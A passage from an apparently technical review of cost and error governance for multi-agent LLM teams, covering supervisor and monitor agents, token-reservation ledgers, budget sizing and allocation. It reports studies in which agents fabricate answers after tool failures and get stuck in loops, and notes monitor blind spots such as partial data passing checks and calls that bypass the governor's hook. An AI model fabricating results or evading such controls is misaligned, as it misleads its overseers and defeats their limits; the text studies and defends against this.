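| DROP (reading) | −5.6% | 81.08 | 79.80 |

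The large gain on AIME amounts to only two more correct answers, because the exam has just 30 problems. Lin and colleagues attribute the occasional losses to the supervisor shortening results too much.

On GAIA, when the researchers switched off the shortening of long results, the token saving fell from 29.68% to 15.96% and the extra time almost disappeared. Switching off error correction or hints left the token saving largely intact but lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points, or about four or five questions. About half of the saving therefore came from shortening, which code can partly do, since a program can cut a long web page or store it and pass on a reference. A program is worse than a model at choosing the relevant passage, but it doesn't make up text. Lin and colleagues report that the supervisor risked omitting or making up details when single results exceeded 200,000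 characters.

In one of their examples, the supervisor recognised pointless work. An agent looking for a dog owner's story from a particular date was paging through a company's 82-page blog. The supervisor told it to search for the date instead, and the team found the answer. The unsupervised team failed, but it had been searching a different company's website, so the hint can't explain the whole difference.

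The supervisor can also get stuck, repeatedly giving advice that fails to end a loop and using up the run's budget. Lin and colleagues therefore limit it to two hints per subtask. Weaker models also reduce the net saving, because they make more basic errors and so set off more reviews.

### Code first, then a model

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) designed the Monitor Agent to catch agents that respond to a broken tool by making up an answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases and made tools fail in nine ways, such as a locked database or a table with missing rows. Without the monitor, agents gave a correct answer in 45.6% of 2,100 runs and a fabricated one in 17.3%. In the rest, they admitted failure or gave no result.

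An early version asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated and blocked it if so. Of 118 blocked answers, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The model was judging facts that it had no means of checking. Kaynar and colleagues replaced this with a sequence of checks in which code does most of the work:

- Code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool's output.
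- If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate it.
- For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved. This check comes before the first objection, because a correct total need not appear in any tool's output.
- In the remaining cases, a model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

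After an objection, the run continues. The agent receives an instruction and may submit a revised answer once, so a mistaken objection creates some extra work but doesn't discard a correct result. During the run, a model also reviews each step once an error has occurred, using simple counts such as the number of identical retries. It can intervene at most five times.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell to 10.8%. Without the model's check of the final answer, 54.7% were correct and 13.4% fabricated, which is close to the full monitor on correctness but less close on fabrication. The paper calls this variant "code-only" but describes only that check as switched off, so the comparison doesn't show what the reviews during the run contribute. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the four agents, had a correct-answer rate 5.7 percentage points lower under the monitor,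 though it also fabricated less. The recalculation, which is done in code, also misread some tasks and flagged correct answers as wrong.

The monitor was least effective when a tool returned part of the data without an error message. Fabrication in those runs fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The reviews start after an error, and in 224 of the 324 runs the monitor never acted. An answer calculated from half a table also passes the check against the tools' outputs. Any filter has this limit, because the model can't correct a problem that the filter doesn't pass on.

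The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agents took 11 steps. At the same ratio, the example team's 38 model calls would lead to about 22 reviews, or 220,000 tokens at 10,000 each. This estimate is probably too high for a normal run, because Kaynar and colleagues deliberately caused most of the errors. They also tested only single agents, with a monitor model stronger than any of them, so the monitor's effect on a team is unknown.

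### A governor without a model

TokenOps uses fixed code for every decision. According to Microsoft's own account, a wrapper around the model client and the tools reads the run's spending before each call, then allows, changes or refuses the call. Microsoft says it keeps models out of these decisions because the thing being governed shouldn't decide whether to stop itself.

Ten rules cover the ways a run's cost can grow. At about 80% of the budget, the wrapper switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt and tells the agent to answer from what it has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, the wrapper limits the output or halts the run. It stores oversized tool results and passes on a reference instead. If an agent keeps repeating an action with the same result, the wrapper adds a correction to the prompt, then halts the run if that doesn't help. Only an operator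 can resume a halted run.

In an early test, two agents in separate processes shared a $2 budget, but each process kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while both passed every check. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger.

In 27 trials, the average cost per run fell 79%, from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the limit rose from 18 to 26. Both figures compare TokenOps with no control at all, so they don't show whether ten rules work better than a plain cap on steps. The number of runs finished within the limit also doesn't measure quality, because an agent that has to answer from what it has will finish more often, but its answer may be worse. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The company says the system is already in use but publishes no data from it.

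Like every hook, the wrapper also can't check a call against the rules or record it in the ledger if the call bypasses it. Running the same rules at a gateway would avoid this.

### Dividing the duties

Code should make every decision that follows from recorded facts: whether the budget covers a call, whether an agent may use a tool, whether an identical call has just failed, and whether the reviewer has approved a change. Neither the agents nor any other model should be able to overrule its refusals, because a malicious web page that misleads the agents can also mislead another model that reads it.

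A model should judge meaning, such as whether two differently worded searches are the same or whether the fourth revision is any closer to acceptance than the third. It should review only cases that code has flagged, up to a fixed number of reviews, and the tokens it uses should count toward the run's budget. Its verdict should normally be a hint or a request to revise, because a model that can block answers may block correct ones, as the early monitor did with 39 answers. Both SupervisorAgent and the Monitor Agent work this way.

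A person should make the decision if an action can't be undone and no recorded fact settles whether it is right, or if a run needs more budget than it was given. Cao and colleagues likewise place human checkpoints at the most uncertain decisions in drug discovery. The number of these decisions has to stay small. Errico warns that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and that people who face a stream of requests start to approve them without reading. If each approval takes five minutes, twelve of them use up the example team's hour. While the person decides, the governor has to hold back the other agents' related actions, or the approval leak that Khan found will make the decision meaningless.

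In the example team's loop, code detects that the reviewer has rejected the change three times and that the researchers have returned the same page each time. It pauses the loop before the next round and sends the exchange to a model. The model concludes that the source the reviewer wants probably doesn't exist and suggests that the reviewer accept the text of the tax rule instead. If the reviewer rejects the change again, code stops the loop, and a person at the company decides whether to release the software without the source.

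## Counting spending so that parallel agents cannot overspend

To decide whether the budget covers a call, the governor subtracts the run's spending from the limit and compares the remainder with the cost of the call. This works for one agent, but several agents running in parallel can together exceed the limit, because a call takes seconds or minutes and its cost is added to the total only when the call ends.

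### The race for the last tokens

Suppose the example team has 100,000 tokens left, and each of its four workers is about to request a model call that may use up to 40,000. The governor checks the balance for the first worker and approves the call. The other three workers make their requests before that call ends, while the balance is still 100,000, so the governor approves them too. The four calls can now use up to 160,000 tokens, 60,000 more than the team has. Programmers call this a race. As in Peng and Wu's example of the two transfers, each check was correct on its own, and only the timing caused the overspending.

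An experiment in *Token Budgets* reproduced the race with real calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. Three agents shared a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The program estimated each call at 31 units, but each cost 23. In all 30 trials, a version that only checked the balance admitted all three calls and spent 69 units. A version with reservations admitted one call and never overspent. The 30 trials are little more evidence than one would be, because the experiment ran with the model's randomness turned off. The faulty version stayed within the cap when the cap was 69 units or higher, so a developer who tests with a generous budget won't find the fault.

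The fault doesn't require several processors either. The faulty program ran one piece of code at a time but switched to the next agent whenever it was waiting for the model's reply.

Even a careful running count can stop only the next call, not the current one, because, as Ye and Tan point out, a call's token use becomes known only when the call ends. In one of their trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. When agents work in parallel, each call in progress can add its own overrun.

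### Reserving before sending

A governor can prevent the race by reserving the largest possible cost of a call before it sends the call. When the call ends, settlement replaces the reservation with the actual cost and frees the rest. In the example, the four workers again ask for 40,000 tokens each, and each call turns out to need 25,000:

| Step | Spent | Reserved | Unreserved |
|---|---|---|---|
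| Start | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| First call reserves 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Second call reserves 40,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Governor refuses the third and fourth calls | 0 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| First two calls settle at 25,000 each | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Third call asks again and reserves 40,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The check and the reservation have to be a single step that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise two workers could both read a balance of 100,000, both subtract 40,000 and both write back 60,000, and the ledger would hold one reservation for two calls. A lock on the ledger prevents this. The governor needs to hold the lock only while it checks and updates the balance, so the model calls can still run in parallel.

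*Agent libOS*, which describes a runtime for long-lived agents, distinguishes a reservation from a preliminary check. The preliminary check rejects calls that can't fit into the budget. This is useful early on, for example before the system asks a person to approve a call. But passing the check isn't enough to admit a call, because the check sets no budget aside and all four workers would pass it.

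A governor that can delay calls doesn't have to refuse the third one outright. If a call needs more than the reserved and unreserved tokens combined, the governor should refuse it, because it wouldn't fit even if every call in flight used no tokens. After the second reservation, the combined total is 100,000, so a call for 40,000 can wait for a settlement.

The reservation is only as good as the figure behind it. Chen and colleagues take the known maximum for a single call, add a margin for counting errors and call the result the quote:

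quote = input tokens + output limit + margin for counting errors

With 23,000 tokens of input, an output limit of 16,500 and a margin of 500, the quote is 40,000 tokens. If the model then writes 2,000 tokens, the call settles at 25,000. Some providers count the input for customers before they send the request. AWS's *Monitor your token usage by counting tokens before running inference*, a guide to Amazon's service for running models, describes a function that does this. For a budget in money, the governor multiplies the input and output tokens by their prices.

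### The four stages of a call

In the design by Chen and colleagues, every call passes through four stages at the Gateway:

1. Reserve. The Gateway calculates the quote, moves that amount out of the account that pays for the call, and writes the reservation and the intended call to permanent storage.
2. Dispatch. The Gateway records that it is about to send the call, then sends it.
3. Settle. When a usage record arrives, the Gateway books the actual tokens as spent and returns the rest of the reservation to the same account. It does this even if the call failed, since a failed call can cost as much as a successful one.
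4. Release. The Gateway checks the result and any side effects, then passes the result on to the agent.

The Gateway returns the reserved tokens at settlement, and releasing the result is a separate, last stage. The Gateway can therefore record the spending on a result and still withhold it. For example, if a web search returns a suspicious page, the Gateway can keep the page out of the next model call while the ledger stays correct.

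The written records help the Gateway recover from a crash. If it restarts and finds a reservation without a dispatch record, it hasn't sent the call and can free the tokens. If it finds both, the call may have run. A governor that kept its ledger only in memory would lose track of both reservations and spending. LiteLLM's documentation, *Budgets, Rate Limits*, describes a similar dependence on stored records. This widely used gateway compares budgets with the spending in its database, so if an operator sets a global budget without connecting a database, the gateway logs one warning at startup and then serves requests past the limit.

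### Why the total stays under the cap

Chen and colleagues divide the whole budget into five parts that always add up to the cap. In shortened notation, the ledger satisfies

H = S + P + A₁ + A₂ + A₃

H is the cap on the run and S is settled spending. P covers calls in flight, including those whose cost is still unconfirmed. The other three terms are unspent credit: A₁ in the accounts of subtasks that have received a budget, A₂ in the general pool for subtasks that haven't, and A₃ in a pool reserved for recovery after interruptions.

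Suppose the example team's operator has set aside 50,000 of the million tokens for recovery, the team has spent 850,000, and the four workers share one subtask account that holds the remaining 100,000. After the third call's reservation, the ledger is 1,000,000 = 900,000 + 40,000 + 10,000 + 0 + 50,000.

Spending can't exceed the cap because each operation only moves credit from one part to another:

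- At the start, S and P are zero, and the three kinds of unspent credit add up to H.
- Granting a budget to a subtask moves tokens from A₂ to A₁.
- Reserving a quote q moves q tokens from A₁ to P. The Gateway refuses the call if the account holds less than q, so no account falls below zero.
- Settling the call at its actual cost c removes q from P, adds c to S and returns q − c to A₁. If the call has stayed within its quote, q − c is zero or more.

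Recovery calls follow the same steps but draw tokens from A₃ and return unused ones to it. No step changes the sum or makes any part negative, so S + P is at most H. The cap therefore holds even if every call in flight uses its full quote.

All of this depends on c never exceeding q. If a call breaks that rule, the Gateway records a violation, stops sending calls and ends the run, even if there are enough unreserved tokens to cover the excess. In the example, the 10,000 unreserved tokens would cover the excess from a call that was quoted at 40,000 and used 46,000. But the violation would show that the quotes are unreliable, and the next excess might be larger than whatever is left.

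### What the proof takes on trust

The model provider must enforce the output limit and report usage honestly, and the Gateway must count input the way the provider does. No one may tamper with the Host or the Gateway, and no call may bypass them. Chen and colleagues exclude violations of these conditions from the threats their design covers. The proof therefore shows that the bookkeeping is sound, but the operator has to verify separately that the numbers entering the ledger are right.

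*Token Budgets* relies on similar assumptions for its own bound and lists several ways they can fail. Users of the agent framework Pydantic AI have reported missing usage data from providers. A provider can add text to a request after the customer has sent it, or change how it divides text into tokens. If the budget is in money, a price change during a run makes the quotes wrong. The paper's simplest method estimates the size of the input from the request's length in bytes. For Anthropic's models, its estimates were too low by a factor of up to 1.88 when tool descriptions were deeply nested, so the program doubles the estimate for these models.

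According to *Token Budgets*, providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. If so, the quote is not an upper bound for models that reason at length before answering. But providers offer several kinds of limit, and some may cover reasoning tokens. An operator can test a particular model by setting a low limit, sending a hard problem and comparing the billed tokens with the limit.

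A governor can't tell from its own ledger whether usage data is false, so the operator should also compare the ledger with the provider's invoices. If the difference keeps growing, some route bypasses the Gateway or one of the assumptions has failed.

### When nobody knows whether the call ran

A worker may send a call with a reservation of 40,000 tokens and get no reply within the time limit. The provider may never have received the request, or it may have processed the request in full and lost the connection while returning the answer. If the governor frees the reservation and the worker tries again, the two calls can use 80,000 tokens while the ledger shows only 40,000.

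*Agent libOS* never treats a timeout, a missing response or a crashed process as proof that a call didn't run. It distinguishes three situations:

- If the ledger has no record of an intended call, no call went out.
- If it has a record and the system can establish that sending never began, the reservation becomes free again.
- If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown. The system charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, and it doesn't automatically repeat the call.

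Chen and colleagues leave the reservation among the calls in flight until the Gateway has established what happened. Other agents can't use the 40,000 tokens whether the reservation is charged in full or left open. Charging it closes the entry, while leaving it open allows a late usage record to return some of the tokens. Leaving it open suits a provider that lets customers look up past requests. It helps if the governor attaches an identifier to each request, so that the provider can recognise a repeated request and the governor can find the receipt for the original.

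Cancelled calls cause a similar problem. Many providers send the answer piece by piece and report the token count at the end. *Token Budgets* warns that this count may never arrive if the governor cuts off an answer halfway. The governor should then charge the full quote, even though the model probably wrote less.

These rules keep the run under its cap, but an unreliable provider can use up the budget without delivering anything. Five timeouts at 40,000 tokens each would block 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the example team's budget. The governor should show these tokens separately from confirmed spending, so the operator can tell whether the team is working too much or the provider is failing.

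### Calls that the token ledger doesn't cover

Web searches and writes to the file store use no model tokens themselves, so the equation doesn't limit them. Chen and colleagues set separate limits on the number of such calls, their duration and the size of their results. A result enters the token ledger later, when it becomes model input, so a 20,000-token web page adds 20,000 tokens to the quote for every call that includes it.

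The limit on tool calls needs reservations too. If the example team has used 198 of its 200 calls and all four workers request a search, a simple check lets all four through. Each reservation can be exact because one search counts as one call, so no budget is reserved and left unused. This no longer holds if layered retries turn one search into 27 requests. The governor then has to either count the requests where they leave the system or reserve all 27.

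Some tools charge an amount that depends on what they find, such as a data service that bills per record. If the tool accepts a maximum, the governor can set one and reserve the corresponding cost. If it doesn't, the governor can't know in advance how much to reserve. The safest option is then to give the tool a separate account at the service with a small balance, so that the service refuses requests once the balance runs out.

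The ledger doesn't work for time either, because parallel calls share the same minutes. Two five-minute calls run in parallel take five minutes, not ten. So the governor gives each call a time limit no longer than the time left in the run, instead of subtracting durations from a total. In the example team, a call that starts after 57 minutes gets at most three.

### Retries, new names and sub-agents

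A cap on the whole run holds no matter how many agents share it, but limits within the run are easier to escape. If every new agent receives a fresh budget, a coder that has used up its tokens can restart under another name and continue. Chen and colleagues therefore attach the budget to the subtask. The Host fixes the list of subtasks before the run starts, and each subtask receives its ordinary budget at most once. If the subtask "update the tax table" has 250,000 tokens and the coder crashes after using 240,000, its replacement starts with the remaining 10,000, and neither a new name nor further restarts by the harness can add to that amount.

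This method is rigid. An agent that runs out of budget because its subtask was harder than expected has to stop, and it can continue only with budget from the recovery pool. Agents also can't create subtasks with their own budgets, so the method doesn't suit an orchestrator that discovers during the run what work is needed.

*Agent libOS* lets agents start sub-agents and also charges each sub-agent's calls to its ancestors. With limits at every level, a sub-agent can spend only what every agent above it still has left. Suppose an orchestrator has 100,000 tokens left and a researcher below it has 30,000. The researcher starts a sub-agent with a nominal limit of 50,000. If the sub-agent requests a call quoted at 40,000, the governor refuses it because the researcher has only 30,000 left, even though the call fits the other two limits.

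Retries inside a single call are easier to miss. *Agent libOS* makes one reservation for each logical model call, but the software may contact the provider several times within that call. The paper states that its counters don't equal the provider's bill. If three attempts each reach the model and use 25,000 tokens, the provider may charge for 75,000 tokens when only 40,000 were reserved. A governor that has to keep a strict cap should make a reservation for every attempt, so the network library must not retry on its own.

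### What over-reserving costs

Reserved tokens that a call doesn't use are unavailable to other agents until the call settles. In the replay above, the third call also settles at 25,000 tokens, which leaves 25,000. The fourth worker must reserve 40,000, so the governor refuses its call, even though the call would have used only the remaining 25,000. Without reservations, all four calls would have run and the team would have finished exactly at its limit, but only by luck. A run with strict reservations can end with almost one full quote unspent.

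A small test in *Token Budgets* shows the effect. An agent with a cap of five cents had 40 tasks, each needing one model call. The program served 22, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for five more calls at the average cost of those served. But the program reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, slightly more than a cent per call, so it could not serve another.

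Across 5,190 calls, the paper's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Asking the provider for an exact token count reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. For the example team's 38 model calls, the delays would total about a minute at most, spread over five agents, which is short compared with a run of up to an hour. On a prepaid account, loose reservations can also tie up money. In the paper's example, a company that spends $500 a day has to keep $3,000 available. If the provider bills afterwards, idle reservations don't tie up money outside the run.

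An exact input count doesn't free the tokens that are reserved for output but never used. In the example, these make up 14,500 of the 15,000 tokens that each call reserves and doesn't use. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes a similar case. AWS limits how many tokens a customer may process per minute, and at the start of a request it deducts the input plus the output limit from this quota. A request with an output limit of 32,000 and 4,000 input tokens that count toward the quota takes up 36,000 at first. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the final deduction is 9,000, because each output token counts five times for the model in question. AWS warns that such a high output limit reduces the number of requests that can run at once.

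The advice is to lower the output limit, and in the second example a limit of 1,250 reduces the initial deduction to 5,250. But the final deduction is still 9,000, which exceeds the amount reserved. AWS can accept this shortfall because the quota controls only the rate of use, and customers pay for the tokens they actually use. A governor with a strict cap can't accept it, so it has to apply the factor of five when it makes the reservation, which gives 4,000 + 5 × 1,250 = 10,250.

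Operators should therefore set an output limit for each role. If they set none, a service may assume the longest answer the model can give, as AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes for one of its interfaces. The reviewer's verdict may need 1,000 tokens and the coder's changes 10,000. A limit that is too tight also wastes tokens, because a call must be repeated if its answer is cut off. Repeating a call with 23,000 tokens of input uses more than the 14,500 tokens that the generous limit left idle, and the idle tokens return to the account when the call settles.

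Reservations also don't determine which agent gets the tokens. In another test in *Token Budgets*, four sub-agents shared a five-cent cap and spent four cents in total. The program handled requests in the order they arrived, so one sub-agent completed eleven calls and another only two.

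## Setting the budget and dividing it among agents

An operator can keep one agent from using up the others' share of the budget by giving each an allowance, a part of the global budget it may use without asking again. The allowances have to fit within the limit for the whole run, so the operator has to set that limit first.

### Sizing the limit from past runs

The best guide to a run's budget is how much similar runs have used. A good choice is a high quantile of that usage, such as the 95th percentile, plus a margin. The average is too low because many runs exceed it.

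Runs that an earlier limit cut off need special treatment because their totals are only lower bounds on the tokens they needed, and perhaps no amount would have been enough. Suppose the example team's operator has records of 100 runs, of which 94 succeeded with fewer than 800,000 tokens and six were cut off at that level. If the operator ignores the six, the 95th percentile of the others might be 690,000, but that amount covers only 90 of the 100 runs. If the operator ranks the six above the others, the 95th value belongs to a run that was cut off, so the operator knows only that the 95th percentile is above 800,000.

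The operator can learn more by repeating the six tasks with a higher limit. Suppose two finish, at 909,000 and 950,000 tokens, and the other four are stuck in loops. The 95th value is then 909,000, and adding a 10% margin gives a limit of about 1,000,000. This figure is approximate because a repeated run rarely uses the same number of tokens as the original.

In the same records, the higher limit adds 1,059,000 tokens per 100 runs, of which the four stuck runs use 800,000 and the two that finish use 259,000. That is about 530,000 tokens for each of the two additional finished tasks, close to the 484,000 input tokens of a normal run. Raising the limit further would finish no more tasks in this sample and would only increase the tokens used by the loops.

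A high quantile estimated from few records is unreliable. The chance that n runs all fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95ⁿ. With 20 runs, even the highest recorded usage would therefore be too low an estimate about 36% of the time. The chance drops below 5% only at 59 runs.

### Calibrating a budget for each subtask

Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a fixed procedure for setting the budgets of individual subtasks. They start from the amount a subtask must have at the start if the Gateway reserves each call's quote in advance. Suppose a subtask makes three calls in sequence, each quoted at 40,000 tokens but using only 25,000. The calls use 75,000 tokens in total, but the subtask needs 90,000, because before the third call it has already used 50,000 and must reserve another 40,000. In general, if call i uses cᵢ tokens and has a quote of qᵢ, the demand is the largest value of c₁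 + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ over all calls j.

The procedure uses records of runs without attacks, separately for each model and each type of task:

1. For each task, take the largest demand among its subtasks.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these values as the baseline.
3. Divide the tasks into five groups. For each task, calculate a baseline from the other four groups and record how far the task's largest demand lies above or below it. An unfinished task counts as infinitely far above.
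4. Sort the n differences in ascending order, pick the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and add it to the baseline.
5. Give each subtask this amount or the quote for its first call, whichever is larger, plus 2%.

The first step matters because a run can fail at any of its subtasks. If each of five subtasks had a budget that was enough 95% of the time, and their demands were independent, 23% of runs would hit at least one limit. Using the largest demand in each task makes the 95% apply to the whole task, but it also gives easy subtasks as much as the hardest one. Once the Host verifies that a subtask is complete, its unused tokens return to the general pool. If the pool can't cover a subtask's full budget, the Host suspends normal work instead of granting a smaller one.

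Chen and colleagues claim no finite-sample guarantee that a budget based on a given number of tasks will cover 95% of future ones. The formula in the fourth step comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can give such a guarantee. But the basic form of that method uses separate data to calculate the baseline and the differences, while Chen and colleagues use the same tasks for both. Even with a guarantee, the budget would be reliable only for future tasks that resemble the recorded ones.

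The formula also needs at least 19 tasks, because with fewer it picks a position beyond the end of the list. One of the paper's five task types had only three training tasks. Another had 23, for which the formula picks the largest difference, so a single unfinished task would leave that type without a budget. The paper describes no fallback for these cases.

### Equal, proportional and negotiated division

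Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide a run's budget among agents. All three start with a reserve, typically 10–15% of the budget, for coordination and unexpected needs. Equal division splits the rest evenly among the agents. Proportional division gives each agent a share based on the estimated difficulty of its work. In a negotiated division, the agents request amounts and a coordinator grants them up to a cap.

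For the example team, holding back 10% leaves 900,000 tokens. The operator can divide them equally or in the ratio 3:2:2:1:1:

| Agent | Input tokens in a normal run | Equal allowance | Proportional allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 140,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| First researcher | 140,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Second researcher | 140,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Reviewer | 32,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 |
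| Orchestrator | 32,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 |

The coder gets the largest share because it must make two more calls each time the reviewer rejects its work. It makes ten calls in a normal run. Equal division gives it 180,000 tokens, which cover 11 calls if only input is counted, so it runs out during the first extra round. The reviewer, meanwhile, still has well over 100,000 tokens that it will probably never use. With proportional division, the coder can complete two extra rounds because its 300,000 tokens cover 15 calls.

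Suppose the first researcher finishes early, after using 80,000 of its 200,000 tokens. The other 120,000 go back to the pool, which now holds 220,000 including the reserve. If the governor gives the 120,000 to the coder, the coder's allowance rises to 420,000. That covers 18 calls, enough for four extra rounds, and the team's total is still 1,000,000.

If the coder runs out of tokens before the researcher finishes, the coder has to wait or draw on the reserve. The governor also has to make sure the researcher's work is complete before giving its unused tokens to the coder, because the researcher might need them later to answer a question from the reviewer.

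A larger reserve with smaller allowances makes such waits less serious, because agents rarely all need extra tokens in the same run. Suppose each of five agents needs 100,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000, and these needs are independent and normally distributed. If each allowance is set at the agent's 95th percentile, the allowances total about 665,000 tokens, but the 95th percentile of the team's combined need is about 574,000. The difference shrinks if the agents' needs rise together, as they often do in a team.

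Ye and Tan describe returned tokens as a subsidy from efficient agents to those that need more. But an agent stuck in a loop will keep using tokens, so it could use up everything the others have saved. The governor should add to an agent's allowance only if the ledger or test results show progress since the last addition, such as the coder's change passing a test it failed before. A cap on additions limits the damage if the sign of progress is misleading.

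Bai and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate their own token use, so negotiation is a weak basis for the first division. It works better for adding to an agent's budget during a run, when the governor can compare the request with what the agent has done so far. Equal division suits a new team with no usage records. After a few dozen runs, the operator can base each role's share on its past use.

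### Telling agents what they have left

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested how much agents gain from knowing their remaining budget, using a small add-on called Budget Tracker. It gives the agent brief advice at the start on how to behave at different budget levels. After every tool result, it adds the number of calls the agent has used and has left. The tests compared agents with and without the tracker under the same limit on tool calls:

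| Task and model | Call limit | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Cost without tracker | Cost with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.64¢ | 2.72¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.89¢ | 3.04¢ |
| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.50¢ | 18.88¢ |
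| Coding, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.59¢ | 23.31¢ |

The largest gain came on coding tasks with a limit of 50 calls. Agents without the tracker averaged 46 calls, so many probably hit the limit before submitting a solution. With the tracker, agents made about as many calls but solved 50% more problems.

Success and cost both rose in every row. Liu and colleagues report a saving of 31.3% in web research, but this came from a lower limit on tool calls, which the tracker made workable. They compared a tracked agent limited to ten calls per tool with an untracked agent allowed 100. The tracked agent cost 6.8 cents per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the untracked one, and was about equally accurate (12.8% against 12.6%).

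A tracker can make agents use more of their budget because they often stop long before it runs out. With 100 calls allowed per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14 searches per question and never reached the limit. The tracker's message includes an instruction to make the best use of resources, which encourages more searching. An operator who wants to save tokens should word the message differently and test the effect.

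The message doesn't enforce the budget. In the web research tests, a program ended the run when the agent had used up the budget for either tool. Ye and Tan also cite research on a method called TALE, which found that models often exceed a tight token budget stated in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues tested single agents. With a team, the governor must also decide which balance to show each agent. If 300,000 tokens remain and the governor shows that total to all five agents, each may plan to use most of those tokens. The governor should show each agent its own allowance and mention the reserve only as something the agent can request.

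### A controller that learns to spend

Training can make budget-conscious behaviour more reliable than a message alone. In *Controlling Performance and Budget of a Centralized Multi-agent LLM System*, Jin, Collins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to decide whether to solve a mathematics problem itself or pass it to one of three stronger models. Their method, CoRL, states a low, medium or high budget in the prompt and sets a limit on the cost per problem for each level during training. The small model earns a reward only if the answer is correct and the cost is within the limit.

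The results on a set of 500 problems show both the benefit and the weakness of this approach:

| System | Correct answers | Total cost | Cost per problem | Training limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 81.6% | $0.19 | $0.0004 | – |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 87.2% | $3.58 | $0.0072 | – |
| o3 alone | 93.8% | $5.64 | $0.0113 | – |
| CoRL, low budget | 90.0% | $4.65 | $0.0093 | $0.001 |
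| CoRL, medium budget | 94.0% | $6.25 | $0.0125 | $0.006 |
| CoRL, high budget | 95.8% | $5.87 | $0.0117 | $1,000 |

With a high budget, the controller was slightly more accurate than the best single model and cost slightly more. With a low budget, it spent less but was still about nine times over its training limit. The medium setting cost more than the high one. On a set of 30 harder problems, however, cost rose with the budget, from $1.98 (low) to $2.33 (medium) and $2.40 (high), while accuracy rose from 72.5% to 79.2% and 86.7%.

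The reward may explain part of the overspending. An answer earns nothing if it is wrong or exceeds the limit, so the controller loses nothing by calling the most expensive model on a problem it can't solve within the limit. The wording of the prompt also affected spending. In an experiment with o3 as the only stronger model, one version of the low-budget prompt forbade calls to it, and the controller made none throughout training. Another version only discouraged them, and the controller gradually learned to make some. Jin and colleagues tested only mathematics problems, so the results don't cover agents that use tools.

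*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) puts fixed bounds around a learned policy. A controller sets a quality target and a discount on the cost of tokens. A second model responds by choosing how much of the conversation to keep, how detailed the prompt should be and how much tool use to allow. Code then moves any extreme choice back into a range selected from tests with real models. Over 300 turns, the average token cost was 17.4% lower than with a cautious baseline, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant. The bounds apply to each choice and don't cap a run's total token cost.

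A learned controller can assign parts of the work to models in place of the orchestrator. The governor must still check the controller's spending, because training changes how often the controller overspends but doesn't rule it out.

### What Agent Contracts tested

Ye and Tan tested limits on a small team. A coder wrote solutions to 70 programming problems, and a reviewer ran tests and either approved the code or asked for a revision. The team worked on every problem twice, once with limits and once with far looser ones:

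| | With limits | Without token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 50,000 | None |
| Maximum rounds | 3 | 6 |
| Budget information in prompts | Yes | No |
| Average tokens per problem | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average model calls | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

The governed team used 90% fewer tokens, but the token limit can't have caused this directly. Ye and Tan report a variance of 10.1 million for the governed runs, and a single run at the 50,000-token limit would have roughly tripled it, so no governed run can have reached the limit. The reduction must have come from the prompts, the lower maximum number of rounds, a separate cap of six model calls, or some combination of these. Measuring the effect of each would require changing one at a time.

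Without the token limit, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so a few runs with very high token use must have accounted for much of the total. Preventing such runs is a good reason to have a governor, but the saving on a typical problem may be well below 90%.

The governed team solved 37 problems and the other team 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't show that the two teams were equally successful. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from 16 percentage points worse to 2 points better for the governed team. Another of their experiments suggests that tight limits reduce success somewhat. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with no extended reasoning and eight seconds per puzzle solved 70%, while one with medium reasoning and 30 seconds solved 86%.

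Even if the loss is real, the governed team used far fewer tokens per solved problem, about 6,500 against 57,700 for the other team. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much an unsolved problem matters. A company could use some of the saved tokens for a second attempt, but Ye and Tan didn't test whether that would close the gap.

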